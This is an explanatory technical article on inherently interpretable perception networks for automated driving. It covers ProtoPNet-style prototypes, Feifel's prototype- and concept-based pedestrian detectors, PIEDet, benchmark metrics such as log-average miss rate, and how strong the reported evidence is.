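# Inherently interpretable perception networks for autonomous driving

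## What it means to build a perception network to be interpretable

An inherently interpretable perception network is a neural network that recognises things in images and whose computation passes at some point through a step a person can inspect, such as a comparison with stored examples, a list of named features or a rule. An ordinary network gets from pixels to output through a very large number of intermediate values that nobody has given a meaning. In an automated car, both kinds find pedestrians, read traffic signs, and mark lanes and road surface. Researchers build interpretable networks in the hope that engineers can find errors more easily and make a better case that the car is safe.

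Perception is the first stage of the driving software. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides that software into perception, localisation (working out where the car is), planning and control, and defines perception as extracting the road surface and detecting objects on the road. Cars carry lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, but the networks discussed here work on camera images. If the network misses a pedestrian and no other sensor detects them, the planner will plan as if the road were clear.

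### From a street image to a prediction

Suppose a car's camera takes a picture of a street with two parked cars and a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The network receives the picture as a grid of pixels, say 2,048 wide and 1,024 high, with three colour values per pixel. The first and usually largest part of the network, the feature extraction, consists of many layers that turn this grid into a coarser one. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to larger patterns. If the final grid has one position for every 16 by 16 pixels, it has 128 times 64, or 8,192, positions, each holding a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Each vector is called a latent representation, and the space containing these vectors is called the latent space. A latent representation summarises one region of the image, which in practice is much larger than 16 by 16 pixels because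 each layer mixes in information from neighbouring positions.

Nobody decides what the numbers in a latent representation stand for. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights until the output fits the labels, and the numbers come to encode whatever helps produce that fit. A pedestrian's legs might slightly raise forty of these numbers, and a lamp post might raise thirty of the same forty.

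The last layers, the prediction heads, turn latent representations into output. Their form depends on the task:

- In classification, the network gives one label to a whole image or to a crop of it, for example "stop sign".
- In detection, the output has to include the place and number of the objects. A pedestrian detector may have one head that scores every grid position for the presence of a pedestrian and another that estimates the size of the box around them.
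- In segmentation, the network labels every pixel as road, pavement, car, person and so on.

The heads are small, often little more than a weighted sum, so a person could follow the arithmetic if the terms had meanings people could understand. Most designers of interpretable networks therefore leave the feature extraction as it is and work on the latent space, where they try to give the terms such meanings. But the step from pixels to latent representations stays as opaque as before.

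### How benchmarks score the output

Research in this field often uses two datasets, Cityscapes and CityPersons. Marius Cordts and colleagues released Cityscapes in 2016. It contains 5,000 street images from 50 cities, mostly in Germany, in which annotators labelled every pixel, and its benchmark scores 19 classes. In 2017, Shanshan Zhang, Rodrigo Benenson and Bernt Schiele added CityPersons, which puts boxes around the people in the same images. The images were taken by day in decent weather, so a good score on either dataset is no evidence that a network works at night or in snow.

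For classification, plain accuracy (the share of correct labels) usually suffices. Detection is harder to score, because every detector attaches a confidence to each box and the user chooses the threshold above which a box counts. A low threshold finds more pedestrians and also raises more false alarms. The usual score on CityPersons, the log-average miss rate, covers a range of thresholds. It takes the share of pedestrians missed, $m_i$, at nine fixed rates of false alarms, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 per image, and forms their geometric mean:

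$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\ln m_i\right)$$

A simplified example uses three miss rates instead of nine and a test set of 100 images with 100 pedestrians. At a strict threshold, the detector raises 1 false alarm and misses 40 people; at a looser one, it raises 10 and misses 20; at a very loose one, it raises 100 and misses 10. The geometric mean of 40%, 20% and 10% is 20%, while the ordinary average is 23.3%. Lower is better, and halving any one rate reduces the geometric mean by the same proportion, whether the rate falls from 40% to 20% or from 10% to 5%. Researchers concerned with safety sometimes compute a filtered log-average miss rate, which restricts the measure to a group such as clearly visible pedestrians nearby, because missing them is a more immediate danger than missing someone distant and partly hidden.

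Segmentation papers mostly report mean intersection over union. The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the ground truth assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mean is taken over all classes. If an image has 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, and the network labels half of the pedestrian pixels as road and everything else correctly, road scores 90/95, or about 0.95, and pedestrian scores 5/10. The mean is only about 0.72, although 95% of the pixels have the right label, because the measure is designed to give small classes as much weight as large ones.

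Both scores depend only on the network's output. Two networks can get the same scores even if only one computes its answer from readable parts, so interpretability requires separate evidence.

### Built in, or added afterwards

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished network. A common example is the saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output. The alternative is to build the network so that its prediction runs through parts people can inspect. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun et al., 2025) treats "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as names for the same idea, a model that gives its explanation together with its prediction and needs no external explainer.

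Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for building interpretability into models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019. She mainly argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

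Even an explanation that reproduces a model's predictions can rely on entirely different features. Saliency maps also show which part of an image the network uses, but not how it uses it. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and the maps look nearly the same. If a detector fires on a lamp post, such a map would show an engineer that it responded to the lamp post, but not why. Adding an explanation model to a faulty network also gives the engineer a second model to debug.

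The standard objection to restricting a network to readable parts is that it will be less accurate. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes two camps, one holding that simpler models lose performance and the other that the loss seldom shows up in practice, partly because nobody measures interpretability objectively. Post-hoc methods avoid the question because they don't change the network's accuracy.

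Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She criticizes a widely copied diagram from the US defence research agency DARPA, which plots accuracy against explainability as a smooth falling curve, because its axes have no units and it isn't based on data. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpretable models helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions by much more. She also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, interpretable models exist. A finite dataset usually admits many models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, and if that set is large and varied, it probably contains some simple models.

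This carries over to images less well than the title of Rudin's paper suggests. In the grid data, as in her examples from criminal justice and credit, each column of the table already means something, but a single pixel does not. Rudin concedes that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability. The Rashomon argument shows at most that a good interpretable model is likely to exist, and she grants that finding it may be hard. Her only evidence for vision is a single architecture that she co-authored.

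### ProtoPNet: this looks like that

That architecture is the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2018) introduced to tell 200 species of birds apart. Most prototype networks for driving borrow from it.

The feature extraction is that of an ordinary image classifier. It turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 latent representations. Behind it sits a layer of prototypes, ten for each species. A prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent representation, and training sets its values. For each prototype $p$ the network computes the squared distance to every latent representation $z$ in the grid and converts it into a similarity:

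$$s = \log\frac{\|z-p\|^2+1}{\|z-p\|^2+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score is high when the two vectors nearly coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. It is about 2.4 at a squared distance of 0.1, 0.7 at 1 and 0.1 at 10. The network keeps the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype. In one of the paper's illustrations, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

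The last layer computes a score for each species as a weighted sum of the prototype similarity scores, and the softmax function turns the species scores into probabilities. For example, a picture of a red-bellied woodpecker has similarity scores of 6.499 for the head prototype and 4.392 for the wing prototype. With weights of 1, these two prototypes would add about 10.9 to the species' score. A reader can check these numbers to see which comparison decided the classification.

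Training has three stages, which can repeat. In the first, the optimiser adjusts the feature extraction and the prototypes together. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, the training objective has one term that pulls at least one region of each image towards a prototype of its own species in the latent space, and another that pushes all regions away from the prototypes of other species. The last layer stays fixed during this stage, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own species and −0.5 to every other. The third stage adjusts those weights and drives the negative ones towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "it is this species because it is not that one".

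The second stage gives the method its name. After the first stage, a prototype is only a point in the latent space, with no image to show for it. Chen and colleagues therefore move each prototype onto the nearest latent vector of a region from any training image of the same species, so that the network can display that region as the prototype's meaning. They prove that, under certain conditions, a short enough move preserves every correct prediction that the network made with a sufficient margin. The displayed region does not show what the feature extraction encoded about it, such as colour, shape or the twig behind the bird, and later work has emphasised this gap.

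Two things make this design hard to use in traffic. First, it keeps only the highest score for each prototype, which discards how many matches there are and where they are. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of prototype networks of this kind, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) list the inability to count among the limits of these models, since one matching head and five matching heads can give the same score. A pedestrian detector has to keep the whole map of similarities. Second, the main experiments used images already cropped to the bird, but a detector has to find the object itself.

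### The cost in accuracy

Rudin describes prototype networks as approximately as accurate as the networks from which they derive. Chen and colleagues' results support the qualifier "approximately". They tested six feature extractors on cropped bird images. The prototype version was more accurate by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points with the two older VGG extractors, but less accurate by 0.3 to 3.5 points with the four ResNets and DenseNets. On uncropped images, single prototype networks reached only 73% to 76% accuracy. Combining three of them raised this to 80.8%, while the best conventional models in the comparison were above 84%.

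Later evidence is mixed. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports on classifiers that first score a list of named concepts and then decide from those scores alone. Its improved version still trails two black-box methods, by 3.45% and 2.44% on average. Accuracy should also be interpreted with caution, because a list of 512 random words in place of concepts still gave strong results. Elhadri and colleagues call the predictive performance of prototype networks non-competitive and say these models often run more slowly than black boxes, which is a drawback in a car.

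By contrast, a newer design, *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), fixes the prototypes in advance as mutually perpendicular directions, a few for each class, and trains the feature extraction to line up with them. In its developers' own tests on five image collections (birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers), it consistently outperformed the same networks without the interpretable part. The drawback for someone reading its explanations is that, without a projection step, no prototype exactly matches a region of a training image.

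*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a human study of six ordinary vision transformers, finds no correlation across more than 15,000 responses between how well people could interpret a model's features and how well the model performed on any benchmark examined. This result doesn't imply a trade-off between interpretability and performance, but it suggests that networks don't become easier to interpret just by becoming more capable.

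Making a network interpretable probably doesn't have to reduce its accuracy, though in practice interpretable networks often lose a few points. All of these figures come from image classification, so they don't establish how interpretability would affect a pedestrian detector's miss rate.

### How many such networks exist for driving

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) identifies very few perception methods that are interpretable by design. The survey covers 84 papers, chosen from some 270 candidates found by searching three literature databases between 22 and 26 September 2023. Of these papers, 22 present methods that are interpretable by design. Seven of the 22 concern perception, 14 concern planning and prediction, and one concerns control.

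| Work | Task | What a person can inspect | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaghazardi and colleagues | traffic-sign classification | a logical rule over colour, shape and similar features | own dataset |
| Feifel and colleagues | pedestrian detection | learned prototypes | CityPersons |
| Losch and colleagues | segmentation | channels tied to named visual concepts | Cityscapes |
| Plebe and colleagues | segmentation of lanes and cars | a latent space organised by lane and car | SYNTHIA |
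| Oltramari and colleagues | scene understanding | a knowledge graph | nuScenes |
| Martinez and colleagues | predicting where drivers look | links between image features and driving conditions | DR(eye)VE |
| Yoneda and colleagues | sun-glare recognition | a heat map | own dataset |

Only five of the seven papers clearly qualify. Yoneda and colleagues compute their heat map with Grad-CAM, which most researchers would call a post-hoc method, and Martinez and colleagues predict the driver's gaze instead of what is on the road. None of the seven includes a user study, and Kuznietsov and colleagues complain that many of the motivating claims in this literature therefore remain untested. Their definition is also stricter than the practice. It requires the design to reveal the causal relationship between input and output, whereas a network with prototypes reveals it only from the latent space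 onwards.

The search required words such as "safe" or "trust" in the title, keywords or abstract, so it would have missed a paper on prototypes for street segmentation that used none of them. The true number of relevant papers is higher, though probably not by an order of magnitude.

More recent surveys are general, and they do not suggest that the gap has closed. Elhadri and colleagues collected 53 papers on prototype networks, published in 17 leading venues between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 42 deal with images, and the models mostly tell similar species or products apart, as ProtoPNet did. The number of papers rose until 2023 and fell over the next two years. Elhadri and colleagues also list open problems in safety and practical use, and they found no paper in their collection that offers a solution to any of them.

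Ji and colleagues sort self-interpretable networks into five families, three of which cover nearly everything researchers have tried on street images. The first structures the latent space with learned prototypes, as ProtoPNet does. Training finds these reference vectors, and people interpret them afterwards. The second uses named concepts. Labels tie a direction or a channel to something like a leg or a wheel, which settles its meaning in advance but requires annotated parts. The third brings in outside knowledge, such as the rule that a stop sign is red and octagonal, or a knowledge graph (a network of entities and relations) that holds many such facts. Researchers evaluate these networks in four ways. Benchmark experiments measure how the structure affects miss rate or overlap, and measurements of the latent space test whether representations of the same concept lie together. Perturbation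 tests check whether the displayed explanation matches what the network computes, and human studies check whether people can use it. A few researchers have also tried to fit such a network into a safety argument, a structured case that links a safety goal to evidence.

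## Detection experiments with prototypes learned from data

Patrick Feifel, a doctoral student at the University of Oldenburg and the carmaker Opel, adapted the prototypes of the bird classifier ProtoPNet to pedestrian detection, where the network must predict at every position of the latent space whether a person is there. *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, 2021) presented a first version, CSPP. Feifel revised the design in his dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, which he defended in December 2025, and renamed it prototype-based pedestrian detection (PPD).

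Both versions start from CSP, an ordinary detector that treats a pedestrian as a point. One head scores how likely each position is to be the centre of a pedestrian, and another estimates the pedestrian's height. The dissertation's version also predicts the width and a small offset that corrects for the coarse grid. Feifel puts prototypes only in the centre head. An engineer can therefore inspect why the network reported a pedestrian, but the size of the box still comes from layers that can't be interpreted.

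### How a distance becomes a detection

The latent space of these detectors has one position for every 4 by 4 pixels, or 131,072 positions for a full Cityscapes image, and each position holds a vector of 256 numbers. PPD has four prototypes of the same length. At every position it computes the squared distance between the latent representation $z$ and each prototype $p_l$:

$$\Delta_l=\sum_{k=1}^{256}(z_k-p_{l,k})^2$$

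The network then reverses the sign of each distance, so that a small distance becomes a high similarity. To normalise the similarities, it subtracts each prototype's average and divides by its standard deviation, both measured in training. Raw distances have no natural scale, and in Feifel's plots of the trained network they nearly all lie between 2.42 and 2.44. Normalisation shows which are unusually small.

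In the last two steps, the network forms a weighted sum of the four normalised similarities $\hat s_l$, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability:

$$P(\text{pedestrian centre})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_1\hat s_1+\alpha_2\hat s_2+\alpha_3\hat s_3+\alpha_4\hat s_4+\eta)}}$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the squared distance to each prototype averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one latent representation has distances of 3.5, 5.0, 4.5 and 5.5. The normalised similarities are 3, 0, 1 and −1. With all weights at 1 and a constant of −1, the sum is 2 and the probability is 88%. An engineer could see directly that the first prototype contributes the most to this result.

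However, Feifel's formula allows negative weights. If a prototype had a negative weight, closeness to it would count as evidence against a pedestrian, so a reader of the explanation has to check the weights as well as the distances.

The 2021 version kept ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity but put the plain distance $d$ in place of the squared one:

$$s=\log\frac{d+1}{d+0.0001}$$

which gives about 9.21 at a distance of 0, 2.40 at 0.1 and 0.69 at 1. Going from 0.1 to 0 therefore adds far more than going from 1 to 0.1, and one nearly perfect match can dominate the sum. With the negative squared distance of PPD, it is the other way round: the step from 1 to 0.1 adds 0.99 and the step from 0.1 to 0 adds only 0.01. Feifel calls the new measure simple and reports no experiment that compares the two.

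### How training places the prototypes

The usual detection losses would not by themselves make pedestrians gather around the prototypes. Feifel adds a cluster loss, which runs over the $N$ pedestrian centres in an image:

$$L_{\text{cluster}}=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{centres}}\ \min_{l}\|z-p_l\|^2$$

For each centre, the optimiser finds the nearest prototype and reduces the distance to it. The separation loss has the same form with a minus sign, and it runs over the $N^-$ positions that lie outside every pedestrian box:

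$$L_{\text{separation}}=-\frac{\lambda}{N^-}\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{background}}\ \min_{l}\|z-p_l\|^2$$

This pushes the background away from whichever prototype it is closest to. Both losses have a small weight, $\lambda = 0.001$.

Because the cluster loss only involves the nearest prototype, it can go wrong early. If one of the four happens to start closest to most pedestrians, training moves it closer still, and it ends up taking every case while the others stay where they began. The dissertation therefore adds a regulariser, which the 2021 version lacked. It uses the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, and applies it to the distances between one pedestrian centre and the $n$ prototypes:

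$$G=\frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{l}|\Delta_k-\Delta_l|}{2n^2\bar\Delta}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the mean distance. Distances of 1, 5, 5 and 5 give a penalty of about 0.19, and four equal distances give none.

Feifel introduces this term to make the prototypes more diverse, and it does keep prototypes from going unused. But it is an odd way to get diversity, because four identical prototypes would have equal distances to every pedestrian and incur no penalty. A prototype that specialised in people seen from the side would raise the penalty, because it would be near some pedestrians and far from others. Feifel seems aware of this tension, since he writes that the term must not stop the prototypes from learning different appearances and needs a balanced weight (he uses 0.01). He tested only one version of PPD, so the results do not show what the term contributed.

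PPD also omits the stage in which ProtoPNet moves each prototype onto a region of a training image, so a PPD prototype remains a point in the latent space with no image attached to it. Feifel interprets a prototype by looking up the pedestrians whose latent representations lie closest to it.

He shows the five nearest pedestrians for each of the four prototypes and concludes that the prototypes' characteristics are "hard to distinguish". He adds that it remains unclear why a given pedestrian is assigned to one prototype rather than another. This is a serious limitation for a network meant to be interpretable, because an engineer can learn that a detection came from closeness to prototype 3 but not what prototype 3 means. The regulariser may have contributed to this by favouring equal distances, but testing that guess would require a training run without it.

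### The 2021 results on CityPersons

Feifel and colleagues tested CSPP on the CityPersons validation images. The dataset's standard benchmark uses the "reasonable" subset, which contains pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with at most 35% of the body hidden. The table gives log-average miss rates in percent for this subset and two harder ones.

| Network | Reasonable | Heavily hidden | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
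| CSP, as published | 11.00 | 49.30 | 16.00 |
| CSP without offset, as published | 11.40 | 49.90 | 18.20 |
| CSP, simplified | 14.90 | 53.85 | 21.18 |
| CSPP, one prototype | 14.72 | 52.31 | 19.82 |
| CSPP, four prototypes | 13.78 | 49.18 | 20.68 |

With four prototypes, the interpretable network's miss rate for pedestrians was 1.1 percentage points lower than the simplified baseline's. This uses the baseline figure of 14.90% from the paper's table, but the text gives 15.52%, so the gain could be 1.7 points. The improvement was largest for heavily hidden people, at 4.7 points, though every network in the table missed about half of them. Using a single prototype hardly changed the main score.

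This comparison is weak because its baseline is simplified. Feifel and colleagues removed offset prediction and the averaging of weights over training from CSP so that it would match their own network. The published figures suggest that the offset is worth only 0.4 points. The remaining 3.5 points, about three times the gain from prototypes, come from the averaging or from other differences between the two implementations. These results therefore don't show whether prototypes would still help a complete detector.

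The paper acknowledges that the choice of one and four prototypes was arbitrary. Its goal was to support a safety argument, not to achieve record performance. The experiments work as a proof of concept, showing that a detector can base its centre scores on distances to four learned vectors and still find pedestrians about as well as the same detector without prototypes.

### Sorting pedestrians by distance and visibility

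Feifel's dissertation corrects the baseline by including offsets and weight averaging in the ordinary detector. With HRNet, its strongest feature extractor, this detector reaches 8.8% on the reasonable subset. The lowest figure among the published detectors he lists is F2DNet's 8.7%. He gives no figure for PPD itself on this benchmark because he had come to doubt that it measures the right thing, as it counts a person on a distant park bench as much as a person stepping in front of the car.

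His alternative divides pedestrians by their distance from the car. The foreground extends to 24 metres, the distance within which a car travelling at 30 km/h can no longer stop in time. The background extends from there to 48 metres, the corresponding distance for 50 km/h, and everyone beyond is in the far background. He calculates the stopping distance as

$$2+4+\left\lceil\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}\right\rceil+\lceil v\,t\rceil$$

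with a safety gap of 2 metres, 4 metres from the car's rear axle to its front, a speed $v$ in metres per second, a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.3 (a slippery road), gravity $g$ and a processing time $t$ of 0.4 seconds. With these values the formula actually gives 22 and 45 metres instead of 24 and 48, a small discrepancy that would move a few people from one group to another.

The second criterion is visibility. Within each pedestrian's box, Feifel counts the pixels of the pedestrian and the pixels of nearer objects such as cars or trees. If the objects make up more than half of the total, the pedestrian counts as hidden by the environment. He applies the same test to other people in the box, which gives a group hidden by the crowd. Everyone else counts as "clearly visible", even though a parked car may take up nearly as many pixels in the box as the pedestrian does.

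The 500 validation images of Cityscapes contain 2,939 pedestrians. Of these, 416 are clearly visible in the foreground and 662 are clearly visible in the background. Feifel considers these two groups the most relevant to safety. The filtered log-average miss rate is the usual log-average miss rate, except that misses are counted in only one of these groups.

Feifel also computes a more lenient variant that counts only ghost detections, his term for false alarms with no connection to any pedestrian. It leaves out boxes that are centred on a real pedestrian but have the wrong size, and boxes that overlap a pedestrian too little to count as a match. In both cases, the car would brake for a person who really is there. Because fewer false alarms count, the detector can use a lower confidence threshold at the same nominal false-alarm rate, so the miss rates are usually lower.

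### PPD against its baseline

Feifel compared PPD with the baseline, using DLA, a medium-sized feature extractor, for both. All values are filtered log-average miss rates in percent.

| Network | Nearby, ghosts only | Nearby, all false alarms | Farther, ghosts only | Farther, all false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, first training | 2.61 | 3.75 | 2.87 | 4.10 |
| Baseline, retrained | 1.16 | 2.18 | 3.07 | 5.07 |
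| PPD | 0.16 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 6.89 |
| Baseline with HRNet, retrained | 0.08 | 1.00 | 2.71 | 4.93 |

Feifel emphasises the drop from 1.16% to 0.16% for clearly visible people nearby. PPD does worse farther away, with 3.66% against 3.07%. When all false alarms are counted, the pattern is the same, but PPD's disadvantage at a distance grows to 1.8 points.

These percentages represent very few people. At a single threshold, one percentage point is about four pedestrians in the nearby group and six to seven in the farther group. With all false alarms counted, PPD misses roughly five fewer pedestrians in the nearby group and roughly twelve more in the farther group.

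The 0.16% also depends on a value that the dissertation's formula doesn't specify. One missed person out of 416 is 0.24%, so a geometric mean below that is possible only if PPD missed nobody at one or more of the nine false-alarm rates. The measure takes the logarithm of each miss rate, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the evaluation program must replace zero with some tiny number.

The value that replaces a zero can change the score greatly. A detector that misses five people at all nine rates scores 1.20%. If it misses nobody at one of those rates, it scores 0.71% when the program replaces the zero with 0.0001, and 0.15% when the program uses 0.0000000001. So a gap as large as the one Feifel reports could come from a single rate at which one network missed a few people and the other missed none. The dissertation doesn't show that this happened, but the comparison with all false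 alarms, 0.92% against 2.18%, is safer to rely on because a score of 0.92% doesn't require a zero at any rate.

The first two rows of the table show the same ordinary detector, without prototypes, trained twice. After each pass through the training images, Feifel evaluates the network and saves a copy, called a checkpoint, and the best checkpoint becomes the final network. In the second training, he used his new measures to choose it. The nearby miss rate for ghosts fell from 2.61% to 1.16%, a bigger change than the one he attributes to prototypes, while the results farther away got worse. PPD improves further nearby and gets worse again at a distance. The prototypes may favour people close to the car, but a lucky choice of checkpoint would produce much the same results.

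Training runs for up to 50,000 steps with eight images per step, or about 130 passes through the 2,975 training images, and produces about as many checkpoints. Feifel picks the best one on the same 500 images used for the published results. Choosing from so many checkpoints leaves plenty of room for luck, so all the rates in the table are probably lower than they would be on fresh images. The baseline benefits from this as well as PPD, so the comparison is not obviously unfair.

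As the last row shows, replacing DLA with the larger HRNet, without prototypes, gives nearly the same result nearby as adding prototypes to DLA, and a clearly better result farther away. Feifel did not combine prototypes with HRNet, so whether they would improve its results is unknown.

### PIEDet: prototypes at several scales

Pedestrian detection is a narrow test, with one class of object and one dataset. Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *PIEDet*, built prototypes into YOLOv8, a widely used fast detector for many classes. According to the paper, most earlier prototype detectors first propose regions that might contain an object and then compare those regions with prototypes. PIEDet, like PPD, compares every position with the prototypes without proposing regions first.

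YOLOv8 makes its predictions on three grids, with one position for every 8, 16 or 32 pixels in each direction. PIEDet has a separate set of prototypes for each grid, with one per class and one for the background, so a bus that fills half the image and a bus on the horizon can match different prototypes. To explain a "bus" detection, the program enlarges the three maps of bus scores to the size of the image and averages them into a heat map. This takes almost no extra computation because the scores already exist, but it produces only one map per class, so two pedestrians in the same image share a map.

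Three additions to the training shape the prototypes:

- A regulariser drives the prototypes of each grid towards equal length and right angles to one another, so that a region cannot easily match two classes at once.
- A matching loss requires positions inside an object's box to respond to the prototype of its class, and positions outside all boxes to respond to the background prototype.
- Size limits determine which objects take part in the matching loss. On the finest grid these are objects of up to 32 pixels in width and height, on the middle grid up to 128, and on the coarsest grid objects of any size.

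PIEDet's score is the dot product of the latent representation and the prototype, plus a constant. The last layer of an ordinary detector computes the same thing with a learned weight vector for each class. Calling that vector a prototype and scaling it to a fixed length does not make the computation easier to interpret, so the case for its interpretability depends on the training losses. Feifel argues against scores of this kind because two regions of the same class can both score high and still lie farther apart in the latent space than regions of different classes. He also considers distances easier for people to understand.

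Xiang and colleagues report mean average precision, where higher is better. This metric averages the share of correct detections over all levels of recall for each class, then averages the results over the classes. A detected box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half.

| Dataset | Content | YOLOv8 | PIEDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExDark | 7,363 photographs in poor light, 12 classes | 64.4 | 69.1 |
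| RTTS | 4,322 photographs in haze, 5 classes | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| VOC2012-FOG | 11,540 photographs with artificial fog | 58.9 | 63.7 |
| VOC2012 | the same collection without fog | 62.3 | 66.3 |

PIEDet also runs slightly faster than YOLOv8, at 137 images per second against 133. None of these datasets is a driving benchmark, although autonomous driving is among the paper's motivations. RTTS comes closest, because its five classes are person, bicycle, motorbike, car and bus. The gain is also smallest on RTTS, and its test set has only 433 images. Another table in the paper gives the RTTS baseline as 74.6 instead of 74.4, which reduces the gain to 1.4 points.

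Xiang and colleagues switched the additions on and off, which Feifel did not do. With the matching loss alone, precision on ExDark fell from 64.4 to 58.6. The regulariser alone raised it to 66.5, and on the artificial fog it supplied 3.9 of the 4.8 points gained. When they replaced the regulariser with a more common penalty on the similarity between pairs of prototypes, the complete network scored 62.9 on ExDark and 54.7 in fog, below plain YOLOv8 in both cases. Halving the size limits on the two finer grids reduced the score in fog to 58.8, no better than the baseline.

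So prototypes improve a detector only with a particular combination of losses and settings. Xiang and colleagues apparently chose the settings by how well they worked on the test images, since they describe no separate validation images. Much of the improvement may come from forcing the class vectors apart, which could help an ordinary detector just as well.

PIEDet's heat maps did moderately well against those of post-hoc methods. On ExDark, ODAM, one of these methods, was better on all four measures of how the detector's output changes when parts of the image appear or disappear. On RTTS and in fog, each method did better on some of the measures. PIEDet generated its maps in roughly two fifths to two thirds of ODAM's time, depending on the dataset, with about a tenth of the memory. Discouragingly for traffic use, the brightest point of PIEDet's map on RTTS lay on an object of the right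 class only 16% of the time, against 37% for D-RISE, a slower method that masks random parts of the image.

### What a benchmark comparison can establish

Papers on pedestrian detection often change the feature extraction, the loss and the post-processing at once, so readers cannot tell which change helped. Feifel therefore built his own baseline to match his prototype network. In the three projects described here, the prototype version scored near or above its baseline, except beyond 24 metres, where PPD lost accuracy. This is decent evidence that making a detector interpretable with prototypes need not greatly reduce its accuracy.

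The evidence for differences of a point or two is much weaker. If the 416 nearby pedestrians were a random sample, a miss rate of 2% would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. PPD's advantage of 1.26 points nearby and its disadvantage farther away would then each be about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, and chance produces gaps of that size fairly often. This estimate is rough because the published rates average nine thresholds and both networks were tested on the same people. A person-by-person comparison would be more precise, but Feifel gives only the totals. The size of the group also limits what a safety case could claim, because even a detector that missed none of the 416 could have a true miss rate of up to about 0.7%, at 95% confidence.

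Results also vary between training runs of the same design, because each network starts from random values and sees randomly altered images. Feifel acknowledges that other seeds (the numbers that fix this randomness) might yield different results, and Xiang and colleagues used a single fixed seed. Neither reports an average over several runs. Training each network five times would probably show whether PPD's gain at close range is real, and ten ordinary training runs in total is a reasonable amount to ask for.

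More runs would still not show that an explanation is true. PPD's miss rate would be the same whether one of its prototypes responded to coats, to the shadows at people's feet or to the kerb behind them, as long as these appear with pedestrians in the test images. The displayed reason would also be "close to prototype 2" in each case, but the difference might matter a great deal on a street without kerbs. Feifel responded to his indistinguishable prototypes by choosing in advance what they should represent. His next network compares the image with reference vectors for heads, torsos, arms and legs, which it learns from labelled body parts.

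## Detection experiments with labelled body parts

Concept-based pedestrian detection (CPD) replaces PPD's unnamed prototypes with four concept vectors, one each for the head, torso, arms and legs. Labels show which pixels belong to each part of every pedestrian in the training images. An engineer therefore knows that a latent representation close to the leg vector is supposed to represent legs. Feifel, Bonarens and Köster introduced the design in *Leveraging Interpretability* (2021), and Feifel studied it further in his dissertation.

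CPD outputs a body-part map, which gives the probability that a pixel belongs to each of the four parts. It also outputs the usual bounding boxes, which come from a parallel branch with ordinary heads for centre, size and offset. Closeness to the prototypes determined the centre score in PPD, but CPD's concept vectors determine only the map, and its centre score is as opaque as in any other detector.

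### When a position counts as a head

At every position of the latent space, CPD computes the squared distance $\Delta_l$ between the latent representation and the concept vector for part $l$. As in PPD, it reverses the sign, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_l$:

$$\hat s_l=\frac{\mathrm{E}[\Delta_l]-\Delta_l}{\sigma_l}$$

PPD then adds up the similarities to all its prototypes. CPD makes a separate decision for each part, with a learned factor $\beta$ and a learned constant $\eta$:

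$$P_l=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta\hat s_l+\eta)}}$$

A position counts as a head if its probability for "head" is above 50%, which happens when $\beta\hat s_l+\eta$ is above zero. Setting this expression to zero and solving for the distance gives the critical distance, the largest squared distance at which the network still accepts the part (assuming that $\beta$ is positive):

$$\delta^*_l=\mathrm{E}[\Delta_l]+\frac{\eta}{\beta}\,\sigma_l$$

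With an invented mean squared distance of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.4, $\beta=2$ and $\eta=-3$, the critical distance is 1.0 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A position at a distance of 0.2 has a normalised similarity of 2 and a probability of 73%, so it counts as a head. A position at 0.6 has a probability of 27% and does not.

The dissertation prints this formula with a minus sign before the mean distance. With the numbers above, that would give −1.6, which is impossible for a squared distance. The printed formula is correct if the mean refers to the similarities, which are the negative distances, so the mistake is probably in the notation and not in the program.

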